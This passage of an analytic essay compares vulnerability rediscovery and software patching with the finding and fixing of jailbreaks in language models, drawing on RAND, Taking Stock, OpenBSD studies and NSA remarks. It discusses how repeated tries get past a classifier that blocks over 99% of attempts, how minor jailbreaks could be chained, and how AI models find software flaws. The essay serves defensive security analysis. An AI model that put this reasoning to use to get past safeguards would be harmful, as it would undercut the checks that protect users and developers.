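$$e^{-t/6.9}.$$

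After one year, 87% of the group's flaws are still secret and 13% have become public. That is more than twice the median loss of 5.7% a year, probably because a median doesn't reflect how large the losses were in the worst years. After five years, about 48% of the flaws would still be secret at the higher rate, or 75% at the median rate. Five years of searching by everyone else would therefore expose roughly a quarter to a half of them.

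This is real transfer, but an attacker needs only one flaw that still works. Ablon advises people on the attacking side to keep a few flaws for each program. If an attacker has three unrelated flaws in the same program, the chance that at least one is still secret after five years is 86% at the faster rate of loss and 98% at the slower one.

Ablon points out that software flaws may last a long time, and two searchers may seldom find the same one, either because flaws are so numerous or because they are very hard to find. Either explanation is discouraging for a defender who relies on the public to report flaws. Fixing the reported flaws would leave plenty of others if flaws are numerous, while the public would miss most of the flaws a state has found if they are hard to find.

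### A higher estimate from public reports

*Taking Stock* (Herr, Schneier and Morris, 2017) found considerably more overlap. It counted how many of 2,679 serious vulnerabilities, drawn from the public and internal records of four software projects, had at least two independent discoverers.

| Software | Vulnerabilities | Found more than once | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chrome (web browser) | 1,798 | 195 | 10.8% |
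| Android (phone operating system) | 352 | 77 | 21.9% |
| Firefox (web browser) | 472 | 66 | 14.0% |
| OpenSSL (encryption software) | 57 | 2 | 3.5% |
| Total | 2,679 | 340 | 12.7% |

These are revised figures. In the first version, some of Chrome's apparent rediscoveries were flaws that Google's testing software, or a single person, had reported twice. Removing such cases and checking the records by hand lowered the rates for both browsers by about three percentage points.

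The remaining errors probably make the rediscovery rates too low. Once a maker announces a fix, people have little reason to report the flaw again, so Herr and colleagues could usually count only rediscoveries made before the announcement. Criminals who find a flaw don't report it. Records are also incomplete. Two teams found Heartbleed, a flaw in OpenSSL, within days of each other after it had gone unnoticed for years, but OpenSSL's records credit only one team.

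The two studies' results differ mainly because they measure different things. Herr and colleagues measure how often any two people find the same flaw, whatever their skill. Ablon measures how often the public finds a flaw that a highly skilled group already has. Two hobbyists will keep finding the same easy flaws, which raises the first rate. It doesn't raise the second if, as in the earlier example of overlapping holes, they never find the hard ones.

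Figures that Herr and colleagues got from Bugcrowd, a company that runs bounty programmes, fit this explanation. People rediscovered 16.9% of the most severe flaws and 28.1% of those one level down. But the two studies also looked at different kinds of software. About 60% of the flaws RAND studied were in programs whose source code is not public, whereas Herr and colleagues studied open-source projects.

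Herr and colleagues mention one direct check of how often someone else finds the same vulnerability. In 2017, a group called the Shadow Brokers leaked hacking tools from the US National Security Agency (NSA). Someone else had already found one of five serious vulnerabilities in the leak, and the software's maker had fixed it. That is 20%, but with only five vulnerabilities, the true share could be anything from under 1% to over 70%. Herr and colleagues warn against relying on this result.

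Ablon's measure, the overlap with publicly known flaws, is more relevant to the hardening argument because a developer can respond only to flaws that somebody tells it about. Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* objects that the measure doesn't show how often a rival state finds the same flaw and also keeps it secret, which is what most critics of government secrecy care about. That rate matters for deciding whether a government should disclose the flaws it knows about.

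A state may also be able to use flaws that hobbyists dismiss. Herr and colleagues note that an intelligence agency probably has the engineers to combine several minor or awkward flaws into a working attack, while a less capable group has to wait for a flaw it can use immediately. A developer that fixes only the flaws that look serious leaves the rest for an expert to combine, and experts may be able to combine minor jailbreaks in the same way.

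### Whether software gets safer with age

Many years of repairs might add up even if each removes only a few of a state's options, but Eric Rescorla doubted this in *Is Finding Security Holes a Good Idea?* (2005). For three of the four operating systems he examined, he found no convincing decline in the rate at which people reported vulnerabilities. If there are so many flaws that years of repairs don't noticeably reduce the supply, fixing one hardly changes an attacker's chance of finding another.

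In *Milk or Wine* (2006), Ozment and Schechter repeated the test with better data on OpenBSD, a free operating system whose developers put security first. If even OpenBSD showed no improvement, other systems presumably wouldn't either. They collected 140 vulnerabilities reported over seven and a half years, then searched old versions of the code to find when each first appeared.

Of the 140 flaws, 87 (62%) were *foundational*, meaning they were already there when the study began. Reports of foundational flaws fell from 58 in the first half of the study to 28 in the second. Under a reliability model of the kind Anderson used, the estimated gap between reports grew from about 20 days at the start to 42 days at the end. So the original code got safer, but slowly. It took at least 2.6 years to find half of its flaws, and by the model's estimate about a third were still there at the end.

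Fewer reports could also mean that fewer or less skilled people were looking. Ozment and Schechter say they could not measure how much effort went into the search. A jailbreak bounty that stops producing jailbreaks is hard to interpret for the same reason. But their method also misses some improvements. OpenBSD's developers had changed how the system uses memory, which made many remaining flaws less dangerous without removing them.

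Shi, Zou and colleagues, in *Does OpenBSD and Firefox's Security Improve with Time?*, extended the study to 22 years of OpenBSD and added nine years of Firefox. The number of known vulnerabilities per line of code fell with almost every release of OpenBSD, and Firefox followed a similar pattern. The newest releases may look better than they are, because people haven't had time to find their flaws. In OpenBSD, half the flaws survived for more than 477 days and a tenth for more than seven years.

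The improvement came from old code. Shi and colleagues found that the density of flaws in newly added code rose and fell without a clear trend, even though OpenBSD's developers had decades of experience by then. This complicates the idea that an organisation gets better at defence with practice, because the developers got better at removing old flaws but not reliably better at avoiding new ones.

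### Defences against a whole class of flaws

A developer can also make an entire type of flaw harder to exploit. In a *buffer overflow*, a program writes more data than fits in the memory set aside, which can let an attacker overwrite whatever is next to it. OpenBSD's developers added checks that detect some of these overwrites, and randomized the layout of memory so attackers couldn't predict where anything would be. These measures also work against overflows nobody has found yet.

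Ablon's data suggest that this kind of defence affects even very skilled attackers. After software makers introduced new protections in about 2007, the research group began exploiting a different type of buffer overflow. The protections evidently led the group to change its methods but didn't stop it from exploiting software. Anthropic's redesigned classifiers had a similar effect, making universal jailbreaks harder but not impossible to find.

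### Flaws found by AI

AI may increase the overlap between the software flaws that ordinary researchers find and those that states find. Herr and colleagues observe that many rediscoveries happen because two people used similar tools. For example, Google's automated tester for Chrome often found the same flaw as an outsider. If researchers, criminals and spies all search with similar AI models, they will probably find more of the same flaws.

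The evidence from 2026 is still anecdotal. According to a passage quoted on Hacker News, a forum for programmers, OpenAI's Codex Security independently identified signs of four of the six flaws that the makers of dnsmasq, a widely used networking program, later fixed. That would be far more overlap than in either 2017 study, but it concerns only six flaws in one program. Similarly, in the Fable 5 case, Anthropic found that several weaker models could identify the same vulnerabilities as Fable had.

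If this pattern holds, searching widely with cheap models could remove many of the flaws that states rely on, leaving those that only the best models or the best people can find. SC Media's *'Mythos-level' Fable model released to public* describes the worry that attackers will use such models to find flaws before defenders can fix them. About 200 organisations had access to Mythos before Anthropic released Fable to everyone, which gave defenders a head start on finding and fixing some flaws. Whether a model improves or weakens security therefore depends largely on who gets to use it first.

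### States that rely on known flaws

The figures on secret flaws matter less if states seldom need such flaws. In *Software Updates Strategies*, Di Tizio, Armellini and Massacci (2022) built a database of more than 350 hacking campaigns from 2008 to 2020. They attributed these to 86 *advanced persistent threats*, the industry's term for skilled groups that pursue chosen targets over long periods, often for a state. Most of the campaigns used vulnerabilities that were already public, contrary to the usual image of such groups.

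They then calculated how a company's chance of a break-in would have depended on when it updated five common programs, including Microsoft Office and Adobe's Acrobat Reader. The odds of a successful break-in were 4.9 times as high for a company that waited a month before installing each update as for one that updated immediately, and 9.1 times as high for one that waited three months. For example, if a company that updates immediately has a 20% chance of a break-in when attacked (odds of 1 to 4), the chance would be about 55% with a one-month wait and about 69% with a three-month wait.

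Software patching is probably the best evidence for transfer in the history of computer security. Software makers fix flaws for many reasons, often after a report from an independent researcher, and the fixes would have stopped many attacks by some of the world's most capable groups. Companies could have installed only the updates that fixed publicly known vulnerabilities, about 12% as many, with no significant change in their odds of being compromised.

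But even a company that installed every update immediately would have been breached in 14% to 33% of attacks, because some groups struck before a fix existed. The true share could be higher, since the database contains only campaigns that somebody detected and publicly described, which leaves out any state that exploited an unknown flaw without being caught.

Rob Joyce made a similar point from the attacker's side in January 2016, when he ran the NSA's hacking unit. In *Disrupting Nation State Hackers*, Joyce (2016) discussed which defences most frustrate hackers like his own staff. According to The Register (2016), he urged companies to make automatic updates the norm, and said states use zero-days less than people think because other ways in are "easier, less risky, and more productive". He considered stolen passwords more useful than zero-days.

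Joyce knew the subject as well as anyone, but he also had a reason to play down zero-days, because critics were accusing his agency, the NSA, of leaving the public exposed by keeping them secret. Schneier on Security's *The NSA Is Hoarding Vulnerabilities* (2016) quotes the talk and makes this accusation. But Joyce's claim agrees with Di Tizio and colleagues' data, which don't rely on NSA statements.

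Routine repairs make attacks harder for a state. If a company has fixed every known flaw, the state has to steal a password or use a zero-day, and each use of a zero-day risks revealing it. It is less clear how much harder this makes an attack. Ablon found that developing a working exploit took a month or less in over 70% of cases, not counting the time it takes to find the flaw. A month of work is a serious burden for a criminal but not for an intelligence agency.

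Joyce was talking about ordinary corporate networks, where a patient attacker can usually find some neglected machine. The computers at Natanz were a much harder and more valuable target, and someone built Stuxnet to reach them. States seem to use ordinary methods when those are enough, and to develop special ones for targets that justify the effort. If so, good basic defences would stop or slow many state operations, but not necessarily the few that matter most.

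### Patching a program and retraining a model

Anthropic warns against taking the comparison too far, writing in a footnote to its account of the Fable 5 case that software vulnerabilities are generally "more straightforwardly discovered and patched" than jailbreaks. A programmer who understands a vulnerability can usually find the faulty lines, change them and check that the attack no longer works. Some patches fail, and Ozment and Schechter had to allow for faulty ones in their data, but the programmer still knows what the patch is supposed to change.

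A language model has no single faulty line of code to correct, so training changes millions or billions of weights slightly, which makes a harmful answer less likely but not impossible. For example, the classifier that Anthropic trained against the Amazon jailbreak blocks it in over 99% of cases. If a fix fails once in 200 tries, an attacker who makes 200 independent tries has a 63% chance of getting through at least once. Anthropic believes the few answers that get through may not be detailed enough to help anyone.

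Software fixes also last longer. In the last version of OpenBSD that Ozment and Schechter studied, at least 61% of the code had not changed in seven and a half years. Programmers can carry repairs from version to version in the same way, so the whole system could become safer even though its new code did not.

A model trained from scratch is all new code in this sense. The developer can rerun old attacks and train the new model to refuse them, but it can't keep the repaired weights. The evidence from OpenBSD's new code gives little reason to expect that each release would have been safer than the last if its developers had rewritten the entire system every time. Less is lost when a company builds several versions on the same underlying model, because those versions inherit some of the repairs. The problem doesn't apply to text classifiers, which a developer can keep when it replaces the model.

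In one important respect, a commercial chatbot is easier to repair than software that customers update themselves, because its developer can update the safeguards for every user at once. A jailbreak the developer knows about therefore need not keep working for months. When a software maker publishes a patch, its customers have to install it, and large companies often delay because an update may break something else. One study cited by Di Tizio and colleagues found that a company needs more than 200 days to bring 90% of its machines up to date. Much of the advantage that attackers got from known software flaws came from this delay. Central updates don't help with open models, whose users keep their old copies.

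Rediscoveries of jailbreaks are also harder to count. Herr and colleagues could count rediscoveries of software vulnerabilities because the projects had marked duplicate reports or credited more than one discoverer. With jailbreaks, it's often unclear whether two prompts exploit the same weakness or just look alike. Partly for that reason, nobody has published an equivalent of Ablon's 5.7%. A developer could produce a rough one by having experts attack a test system in private, then opening the same system to the public and counting how many of the experts' techniques the public also finds.
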